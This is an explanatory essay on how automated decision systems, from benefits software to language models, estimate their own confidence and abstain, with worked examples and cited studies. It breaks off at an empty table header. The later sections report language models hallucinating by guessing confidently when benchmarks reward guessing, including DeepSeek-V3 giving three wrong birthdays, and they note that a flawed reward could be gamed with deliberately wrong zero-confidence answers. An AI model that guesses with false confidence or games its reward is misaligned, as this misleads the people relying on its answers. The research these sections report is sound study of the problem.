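# AI systems that recognise their own limits when deciding for large populations

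## What it means for a system to know its limits, and why scale matters

Governments, hospitals and traffic authorities use software to make decisions about very large numbers of people, and the software cannot judge some of these cases well. Engineers say loosely that a system "knows its limits" when it can estimate how likely it is to be right about a case and does something different when that likelihood is low. An ordinary machine-learning model does neither and returns a prediction for every input, however strange. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), reports that in 1970 researchers were already studying models that could decline to answer, and that interest has revived as such models have spread into medicine and engineering.

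A benefits office might receive one million claims a year for a housing allowance. Its software reads the income, rent and household details on each claim and estimates whether the claimant qualifies. It can then decide, by granting or refusing the allowance, defer, by passing the claim to a caseworker who decides, or abstain, by giving no decision. A reviewer is anyone who receives deferred cases or checks the system's decisions. The claimant still has rent to pay when the system abstains, so the office needs a fallback, which is an action it takes when the system does not decide. Continuing last month's payment and paying nothing until somebody looks at the file are both cautious fallbacks, but they affect the claimant very differently.

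Designers also have more to consider when a system defers than when it abstains. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that a model that only rejects difficult cases accounts for just its own chance of error, whereas a model that hands cases to a person should also account for that person's errors. If the caseworkers are less accurate than the software on claims from self-employed people, sending them those claims does harm.

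The office is invented, but some real agencies work in similar ways. Nav, the Norwegian benefits agency, decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and pensions with no person taking part. Kela, its Finnish counterpart, automatically cancels a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died, or on some other "clear and undisputed fact". The 13 Swedish agencies that answered a survey by the Swedish National Audit Office (2020) made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automatic. None used AI. This older kind of software applies written rules and doesn't estimate its own reliability, so the agency sets its limits by choosing what to automate. In a chapter for the OECD, Adams likewise found little use of AI in social protection apart from chatbots. Agencies are now starting to use learned models in supporting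 roles. Britain's benefits department is testing one that picks which claims staff should review, and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Confidence, competence and coverage

Confidence is the system's estimated probability that its answer is right, such as an 80% chance that a claimant qualifies. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the system is right. If the system gives 10,000 answers at 80% confidence and 8,000 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

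Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. A system that attached 95% to every claim and was right on 95% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the office decide which claims to pass on. An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Suppose that 9,000 of those 10,000 answers concern employees, and 7,560 are right, while 1,000 concern the self-employed, and only 440 are right. The system is still right on 8,000 answers, or 80%, but its competence, meaning how reliably it performs on a given kind of case under given conditions, is 84% for employees and 44% for the self-employed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how far to trust the test in her own case and has little use for its average reliability.

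Two more quantities describe what happens when the system does not decide everything. Coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the notation of *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), g is 1 for a claim the system decides and 0 for any other. Coverage is then the average of g over all claims, and selective risk is the average of (loss × g) divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Designers can also give some errors a heavier loss than others. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that the two quantities depend strongly on each other, since rejecting more cases can lower selective risk but reduces coverage.

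In a made-up example, the office's system decides 900,000 of a million claims a year and gets 18,000 wrong, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 2%. The office then raises the confidence the system needs to decide a claim. The system now decides 700,000 claims and gets 7,000 wrong, which halves selective risk to 1%. Caseworkers have to read 300,000 claims instead of 100,000, which takes 100,000 hours a year at twenty minutes each. If they get 5% of their claims wrong, errors across the whole office fall only from 23,000 to 22,000. If they get 6% wrong, total errors rise from 24,000 to 25,000, even though the system's selective risk has halved.

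All these figures describe claims the office has already seen, and claims change. Distribution shift is a change between the cases a system's builders used and the cases it now meets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates two main kinds. In covariate shift the inputs change, as when a factory closes and claims with redundancy pay go from rare to common. In concept or semantic shift new classes of case appear, as when parliament creates a category of claimant for which the software has no answer. Shift can make calibration worse even when the software stays the same. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for decisions about detention before trial in the United States. In some jurisdictions that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training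 data, so its thresholds are badly wrong there and courts detain too many people.

A single case can also be out of distribution, meaning unlike those the builders used, even when nothing else has changed. For example, a claimant might live on a canal boat and pay a mooring fee instead of rent, when no past claim involved a boat. Hendrickx and colleagues list other sources of such cases, including faulty sensors and inputs designed to mislead. For new classes of case, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recommends that the model make no prediction, which is sound advice if the system can recognise them.

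### Missing knowledge, chance and the wrong question

Low confidence can have different causes, which call for different remedies. The standard distinction is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the case itself. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, somebody who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but nothing can resolve the uncertainty about the coin before the toss. In the benefits office, uncertainty about a claim from a rare kind of household with a dozen precedents is mostly epistemic. Whether a casual worker will earn more than the limit next month is largely chance, and a caseworker who reads the same file can predict it little better than the software.

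The division is less clean than the textbook version. Apparent randomness may be due to a missing variable. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, two groups overlap on one measurement but can be separated once the model receives a second. A recent proof poses a bigger problem for the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training record comes from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while the question concerns another region, where a hidden fact determines the answer. The uncertainty stays at one bit however many records arrive from the first region, but a single observation from the second removes it.

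The office could easily be in this position. Suppose a new rule on foreign pensions has two possible readings. The office can learn which reading the courts accept from one ruling on a foreign pension, but not from another million domestic claims. Even when a few such cases turn up in the ordinary intake, Young shows that the number of records needed grows as one divided by their share. If one claim in 100,000 bears on the question, 10,000 more claims will teach the office almost nothing. Advice to collect more data is therefore poor unless it includes where to collect it.

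*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that two categories are too few for everything researchers want from them. Its proposal is to start from the decision. Given some beliefs and a loss for each mistake, pick the action with the lowest expected loss; that lowest expected loss is the measure of uncertainty. Take a claimant who is 80% likely to qualify. If a wrong payment costs 1 unit and a wrong refusal 10, paying has an expected loss of 0.2 and refusing one of 8, so the office should pay and its uncertainty is 0.2. Now let a wrong payment also cost 10, because the office will later demand money that the family has spent. Paying is still the better choice, but the uncertainty is 2, ten times higher at exactly the same confidence. If a reliable review costs 0.5, it is worth having in the second situation and a waste in the first. (C. K. Chow's rule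 of 1970 for when to abstain rests on a comparison of this kind.)

None of this helps when the system predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the office has no good record of who qualified, so it trains its software to predict which claims staff will close within a year, and refuses those. Staff close claims when people miss letters, go into hospital or lose their address. Even if the predictions are accurate, well calibrated and free of distribution shift, they should not determine who qualifies for help with the rent. Wang and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target (what the model predicts) and the construct (what the decision-maker cares about). Their example is ImpactPro, a commercial tool for choosing patients for a high-risk health programme. It predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need, but cost is a poor proxy because access to care is unequal. High confidence does not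 rule out such a mismatch, because calibration only compares predictions with the target.

A form that involves no learning can have the same defect. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a home care assessment that asked about foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

### Systems that adjust themselves

Some systems change their own behaviour as well as handing over single cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a self-adaptive system as having a managed part that does the work and a managing part that monitors and alters it. The managing part runs a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge. In the benefits office, it might monitor how often appeals overturn the software's refusals; analyse whether that rate has passed the office's target; plan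 a response, such as deferring every claim from the self-employed; and execute it by changing the settings. People may take part in any step, though the loop typically runs without them. The safety engineers Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, see promise in the design for automated driving but note two weaknesses. The managing part needs a model that detects dangers the managed part misses, which is hard to build. Such systems also typically deal with unpredictable performance and don't address doubts about whether anyone specified the right behaviour.

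### What a large population changes

A caseworker with a hundred files faces the same uncertainties as a system with a million. Scale matters first because even a tolerable error rate affects many people when a system makes millions of decisions. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income figure that sets benefits such as parental allowance. The figure normally matches people's real incomes, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out of date income details in SGI decisions* (2026), but out-of-date information leads to underpayment in around 40,000 cases a year, or one for every 225 decisions. This happens because applicants confirm old details and the agency carries out only limited checks. A confidence score that assumed the stated income was correct would have flagged none of these cases.

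Software also applies its rules the same way every time. This is an improvement over caseworkers who treat identical claims differently, but it also means that a single fault affects every case it applies to, which is the simplest form of what engineers call correlated errors. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software. Wang and colleagues report that Dutch authorities using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data and with no recourse.

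A system's decisions can also make its predictions come true. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how labelling unemployed people as high-risk can have this effect. If the housing office refuses claimants because its software predicts they will lose their homes, more of them will lose their homes, and next year's records will make the predictions look accurate.

Few of these people chose the system. Someone who distrusts one lender's software can, at least in principle, try another lender, but a government usually has a monopoly over the benefits it grants, so a refused claimant cannot apply elsewhere. According to the chapter, this is why the law often requires governments, but not private firms, to have good reasons for the way they decide.

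### Four views and five questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to keep a system within its limits. Some would rely on the system's own confidence, measuring it well and having the system abstain whenever it is low. Others would divide the cases between software and people according to which does better on each kind. More suspicious engineers expect self-estimates to fail in just the cases that matter, and would put fixed limits on what the system may do however confident it is. Those who take an institutional view would leave the limits to legislatures, regulators, courts and the agencies themselves, and think some decisions should not be automated at all.

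They part on five questions:

1. Can a system tell when a case lies beyond its competence? Reliance on confidence needs the answer to be yes, at least most of the time.
2. Does handing a case to a person make the decision safer? In the office's figures above, the answer turned on whether caseworkers erred on 5% of claims or 6%.
3. Does caution in each case make a whole population safe, given that one fault can strike many claims together?
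4. Can a system safely adjust itself while in use, or does each adjustment bring in errors that nobody has tested for?
5. What should happen when the system is unsure, and who decides? For the housing claimant this is the choice between last month's payment and none.

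## The view that a system should abstain when its confidence is low

Supporters of a confidence threshold propose that the benefits office settle most of its problem by setting one number. The system decides a claim when its confidence reaches that number and otherwise abstains and sends the claim to a caseworker. Nobody has to list in advance what makes a claim hard. Almost any classifier already produces some kind of score, so the office can add a threshold to software it has bought and test it on old claims first. The mathematics behind this view is mostly fairly simple and goes back nearly seventy years.

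### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and an undetected misreading usually did far more harm than a rejection. In a paper that year, Chow derived the rule for identifying or rejecting characters that minimises the average loss, and in a 1970 paper he showed how errors and rejections trade off under that rule. Both papers appear in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

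Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, a correct decision a loss of 0 and abstaining a loss of d. If the system is right with probability p, deciding has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is no greater than d when p ≥ 1 − d. The total loss over a million claims is the sum of the losses on each claim, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each one gives the lowest expected total of any policy that uses the same probabilities.

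If d = 0.1, the threshold is 90% and ten referrals count as much as one error. The system is well calibrated, with 99% confidence on 900,000 of the office's million claims and 80% on the other 100,000. If it decides every claim, it makes 9,000 errors on the 99% claims and 20,000 on the 80% claims, for a total loss of 29,000. If it abstains on the 80% claims, it makes 9,000 errors and 100,000 referrals, which count as 0.1 each, for a total loss of 19,000. Referring every claim would give a loss of 100,000.

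The result is sensitive to d. At d = 0.25 the office should let the system decide everything, because d exceeds the 0.2 errors that a referral prevents on an 80% claim. At d = 0.005 it should refer even the 99% claims. The value of d must cover the caseworkers' mistakes as well as their time: if they get 5% of referred claims wrong, a d of 0.1 leaves only 0.05 for wages and delay. Chow's rule uses the same d for every claim and gives no guidance on who should set it.

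Chow's 1957 paper also let some mistakes count more than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Suppose again that a wrong payment counts as 1 and a wrong refusal as 10. With d = 0.1, the office should pay when it is at least 90% confident that the claimant qualifies, but refuse only when it is at least 99% confident that the claimant does not.

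The rule only requires each estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if d is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. Estimates that fall on the wrong side do cause problems, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if the office's software were overconfident about refusals but accurate about grants, a higher threshold for refusals would help.

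Chow also found a way to calculate the error rate without checking the decisions. Each claim that the system decides at 99% confidence adds 0.01 expected errors, so 900,000 such claims add 9,000. This was attractive because people had to inspect documents to find misreadings, whereas a machine could count its own rejections. But the calculation is accurate only if the confidence levels are. If claims marked 99% are right 97% of the time, the office will still calculate 9,000 errors when there are 27,000.

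### Risk, coverage and a guarantee

An office can draw a risk-coverage curve by trying every possible threshold on old claims and plotting selective risk against coverage. In the example, selective risk is 2.9% at full coverage and 1% at 90% coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on such a curve. An agency with a legal limit on errors can fix the selective risk and look for the highest coverage. One with enough caseworkers for 100,000 files can fix coverage at 90% and look for the lowest risk. Chow's rule instead picks the point by weighing referrals against errors. Where the curve is smooth, this is the point where one more referral prevents exactly d errors. The first referrals prevent the most errors, and Chow observed that removing the last few generally takes "excessive rejection".

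The best possible curve comes from a perfect ranking, in which every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with this ideal in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The office's software is right on 971,000 claims, so with a perfect ranking it could decide all of these and abstain on the 29,000 it gets wrong. With its actual scores, it abstains on 100,000 claims, 80,000 of which it would have got right, and still makes 9,000 errors. Rabanser and Papernot trace this kind of gap to chance in the outcomes, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small test samples, and other factors, including imperfect training and distribution shift. The office can work on all of these except chance. Improving one often changes another.

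A curve from old claims is only an estimate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for guaranteeing that the error rate stays within a limit, except with a small probability, δ. The user chooses both the limit and δ. The paper starts from a limit on the error rate because the consequences of a decision are often hard to quantify, such as those of disengaging a car's autopilot. The method needs a trained classifier, a score that ranks its answers, and a fresh sample of cases with known answers. It sorts the sample by score and searches for the threshold that keeps the most cases while meeting the limit. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors would be only δ.

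Suppose the office checks 1,024 old claims, and at some threshold the system would have decided 1,000 of them without a mistake. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were 0.69%, all 1,000 decisions would be correct in about one sample in a thousand, so with δ = 0.001 the bound for this one threshold is 0.69%. But the search tries ten thresholds, and a lucky sample could make the error rate look too low at any of them. The method therefore divides δ by ten, which raises the bound to 0.92%.

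Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on standard collections of labelled photographs, with δ = 0.001:

| Collection | Limit on errors | Errors on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.4% | 60% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), best guess | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, right answer among five guesses | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

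The CIFAR-10 network made about 6.5% errors when it labelled every image, and abstaining on roughly a fifth of the images removed most of those errors. This is the best practical evidence for the view, since the error limits held on new images and the method needed no changes to the networks. The CIFAR-100 results are less encouraging, because a network that is often wrong can meet a strict limit only by leaving four images in five for someone else to label.

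The guarantee holds only if the sample and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. If rents change after the office checks its sample of claims, the 0.92% no longer applies to the claims it decides afterwards. The bound also covers only the average error rate, which can hide a much higher rate in a small group. The system may also abstain far more often on some groups than on others.

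### How a system gets its confidence

The last layer of a neural network usually produces a raw score for each possible answer. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If a claim has a score of 4 for "qualifies" and 1 for "does not qualify", softmax gives 95% and 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest softmax value as their confidence score. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two methods performed almost identically on the CIFAR image collections. On ImageNet, when the network answered only the 60% of images with the highest confidence, its top guess was wrong 10% of the time using softmax and more than 20% of the time using dropout.

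Softmax values may not match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. Temperature scaling was the simplest fix it tested and often the most effective. This method divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax step. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers. With T = 2, the claim's scores of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and its confidence falls from 95% to 82%. If the threshold is 90%, the system would decide this claim without temperature scaling but abstain with it.

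Temperature scaling can correct the cost calculation in Chow's rule, but it barely changes the risk-coverage curve. If the office always lets the system decide the 90% of claims it is most confident about, only the order of the claims by confidence matters. Temperature scaling doesn't change that order when there are two possible answers, and can change it only slightly when there are more. Rabanser and Papernot tried it on CIFAR-100 with three different network designs. Calibration improved each time, but the gap from a perfect ranking hardly changed. An office that reports better calibration may therefore be sending the same claims to its caseworkers as before.

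Deep ensembles can change the order in which a system ranks cases by confidence. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and average their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. Suppose five networks give the claimant on the canal boat probabilities of 99%, 97%, 55%, 98% and 51% of qualifying, while all five give an ordinary tenant 95%. The first network alone would rank the boat claim as safer, but the ensemble ranks it well below the tenant's because its average is 80%. Ensembles of five networks closed more of the gap than any other method in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 comparison. They need about five times as much computation to train and run, which is a modest expense for a benefits office but could matter for a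 system that has to respond in milliseconds.

Rabanser and Papernot also suggest a way to check the ranking. Engineers train another model to predict which of the system's answers are wrong. If it finds the mistakes better than the system's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. In their tests under distribution shift, the gap widened as they corrupted images more severely, and also when a cancer-detection system was given images from a different hospital. Confidence can therefore become less useful on unfamiliar cases, where the office most needs it.

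Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's possible settings, and use the training data to shift weight towards the settings that fit. The prediction is an average over the plausible settings. When there are few relevant records, the prediction can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Credal methods deal with this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) explains that this gives an interval, to be used when the evidence does not justify a precise value.

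*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) combines the two approaches. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), its method trains a neural network for every combination of a set of priors and a set of likelihoods (assumptions about how the data arise). The review reports that the method coped better with distribution shift than standard Bayesian neural networks and outperformed ensembles of them. The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* (2025) suggests using it in self-driving cars and insulin pumps, but describes no such use so far.

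An interval reflects weak evidence more accurately, but Chow's rule requires a single number. If the boat claimant is between 85% and 97% likely to qualify, an office with a 90% threshold would abstain if it used the lower end and pay if it used the midpoint. Using the lower end is more cautious and sends more claims to caseworkers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with developing it over several decades. It needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts it. Its output is a set of answers, and its conformal coverage is the probability that the set contains the right one. (This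 is unrelated to the coverage on a risk-coverage curve.)

The most common version, split conformal prediction, holds some cases out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose the office's software chooses between a full allowance, a part allowance and none, and the office wants 80% conformal coverage. The office has nine old claims for calibration, far fewer than a real office would use.

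1. For each old claim, the office takes the probability that the software gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely. The nine scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.38, 0.70 and 0.85.
2. It multiplies the number of claims plus one by the conformal coverage it wants, and rounds up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so it takes the eighth-smallest score, 0.70.
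3. For a new claim, it keeps every answer with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every answer to which the software gives a probability of at least 30%.

If a new claim has probabilities of 90% for a full allowance, 7% for a partial one and 3% for none, its set contains one answer and the system can decide it. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the set contains two answers, so the system abstains and the caseworker learns that the choice is probably between a full and a partial allowance.

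The proof ranks the new claim's score (the score of its right answer) with the nine old ones. If the ten claims are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. This holds however good or bad the software is, though poor software produces larger sets and so more referrals. For 95% conformal coverage, the office would need at least 19 calibration claims, because with only nine the method has to keep every answer.

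Unlike independent draws from one unchanging source, claims from before and after a change in the law are generally not exchangeable. One response is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in.

The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for any one claimant or group. *A Gentle Introduction* notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case. An office that uses the sets to decide when to abstain may also find many errors among the cases the system does decide. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 new claims get a set with all three answers, which is bound to include the right one, and 600 get a single answer. With 80% conformal coverage, 200 sets miss the right answer, and all 200 could be among the single-answer claims. The system would then get a third of its own decisions wrong, even though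 conformal coverage was still 80%. An office that wants to limit selective risk should use a method designed for that, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missing the right answer to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a known maximum and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose the office wants the system to wrongly refuse no more than 5% of all claims. It takes 100 old claims and counts the wrongful refusals at each threshold for refusing. It then adds one to each count, in case the next claim is wrongly refused, and divides by 101. It picks the least cautious threshold at which the result is 5% or lower. Four wrongful refusals are acceptable, since 5/101 is just under 5%, but five are too many, since 6/101 is about 5.9%. The maths carries over from split conformal prediction, including the need for exchangeable claims.

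Here too the guarantee is an average over new claims and over the calibration samples the office might have drawn. An unlucky sample can give the office a threshold that breaks the 5% limit for as long as it stays in use. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter in this respect because it limits the probability of getting such a threshold. Even when the limit is met, 5% of a million claims is 50,000 families.

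### When a higher threshold makes decisions worse

All this assumes that raising the threshold makes the remaining decisions more accurate. Doku (2026) showed in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that the accuracy of the accepted cases never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, there are no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is on the cases above the band taken together. Suppose that the office's system is right on 95% of 10,000 claims with confidence between 60% and 80%, but on only 90% of the 90,000 claims above that. With the threshold at 60%, it gets 90.5% of its decisions right. Raising the threshold to 80% removes the more accurate group, and accuracy falls to 90%.

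The theorem is simple, as Doku says, and the account of what causes inversions is more useful. Doku separates structural uncertainty, which comes from having too few records of a person or thing, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from missing information about circumstances, especially when these change over time. A score based on the number of past records handles a shortage of records well but can fail when circumstances change, because a claimant with ten years of records may have had a completely different household last year.

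Doku tested this on hospital, shopping and film data. In the hospital test, a system assigned each of 10,000 stays to one of twelve care pathways. When it decided every case, it was right on only 35% of them. Accuracy rose with each increase in the threshold, reaching 64% at 23% coverage, 86% at 8% and 99% at just under 1%. The confidence scores worked and were fairly well calibrated, but under Chow's rule with d = 0.1, people would still have to handle at least 97% of the stays. Abstention can identify the cases that a weak system handles well, but there may be very few of them.

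The clearest failure came from film ratings. Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings and had the system abstain on the least certain predictions. For users new to the system, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as abstention rose to 25% of predictions. When Doku trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than not abstaining. The difference was less than a hundredth of a star, so the result matters mainly because it shows that abstaining can increase error.

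Resetting the thresholds on more recent ratings did not help, as the average error at 15% abstention was 1.032 with the resets and 1.028 without them. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding about temperature scaling, which also leaves a poor ranking largely unchanged. Doku got better results by measuring confidence as the agreement between five models. With that measure, abstaining on a quarter of predictions cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based on how recent the ratings were also beat the simple count, although neither signal removed every inversion. Adding the counts back to the recency score made it worse, because the model then relied mainly on the counts.

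Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one set of film ratings and that all the tests used past data instead of a live system. The tests don't show how often a benefits office would run into the problem, but they do support an easy precaution, which is to group old cases by confidence and look for any band where accuracy drops as confidence rises. In one of Doku's advertising data sets, this check revealed an inversion in a hand-tuned score, and replacing it with a score learned from the same information removed the inversion. Because the check uses old claims, a clean result in March is weak evidence about the claims a benefits office will receive after the rules change in April.

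## Training language models and agents to stop when they are likely to fail

A classifier chooses from a short list of answers and scores its choice, so an office can set a threshold on that score. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes its answers in words. The housing office might use one to answer claimants' questions about the rules, or as an agent that looks up records, edits files and sends letters over many steps. The model computes a probability for each word it writes, but these probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is true, because they are spread across the many ways of phrasing the same answer, and because the model tends to give its conclusion a very high probability once it has written the reasoning that leads there. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to state their confidence accurately, or to stop when they are likely to fail.

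### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and the paper traces them to how developers train and test models.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays are harder to learn this way than spelling because they don't follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements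 is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, so facts that are hard to classify also produce hallucinations. This result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are still not inevitable in a finished product, because a model can abstain.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and compare versions on standard tests called benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no points for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

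*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's. Scoring models on accuracy clearly rewards guessing. It is harder to establish how much of the models' guessing this causes, since developers also use other measures and training methods.

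### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%, as in Chow's rule with d = 0.25.

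Exams for people have long taken marks off for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question. The same model can then guess freely in a quiz and answer more cautiously when mistakes are serious, whereas no single level of caution suits every test if the penalty is hidden. Kalai and colleagues also want this scoring in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because specialised hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

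The 2026 paper tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It combined it with a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the check cut Gemini's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, which would push the model down an accuracy ranking. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

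Telling the models the penalty did not make them judge well enough when to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. An office that relied on the instruction "answer only if you are 75% sure" could expect similarly poor results.

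### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for a factual or mathematical question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model follow its answer with a confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and changed the reward to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts.

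Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximises its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

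The Brier score alone would not achieve this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Some other forecasting scores still have this flaw when a point is added for a right answer. Under the logarithmic score with that added point, an answer that is 50% likely to be right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

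An office can treat an answer as an abstention when the stated confidence, q, is below, say, 0.75, and it can change that threshold later without retraining the model. How well this works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on more questions of this kind and on six new question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

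| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
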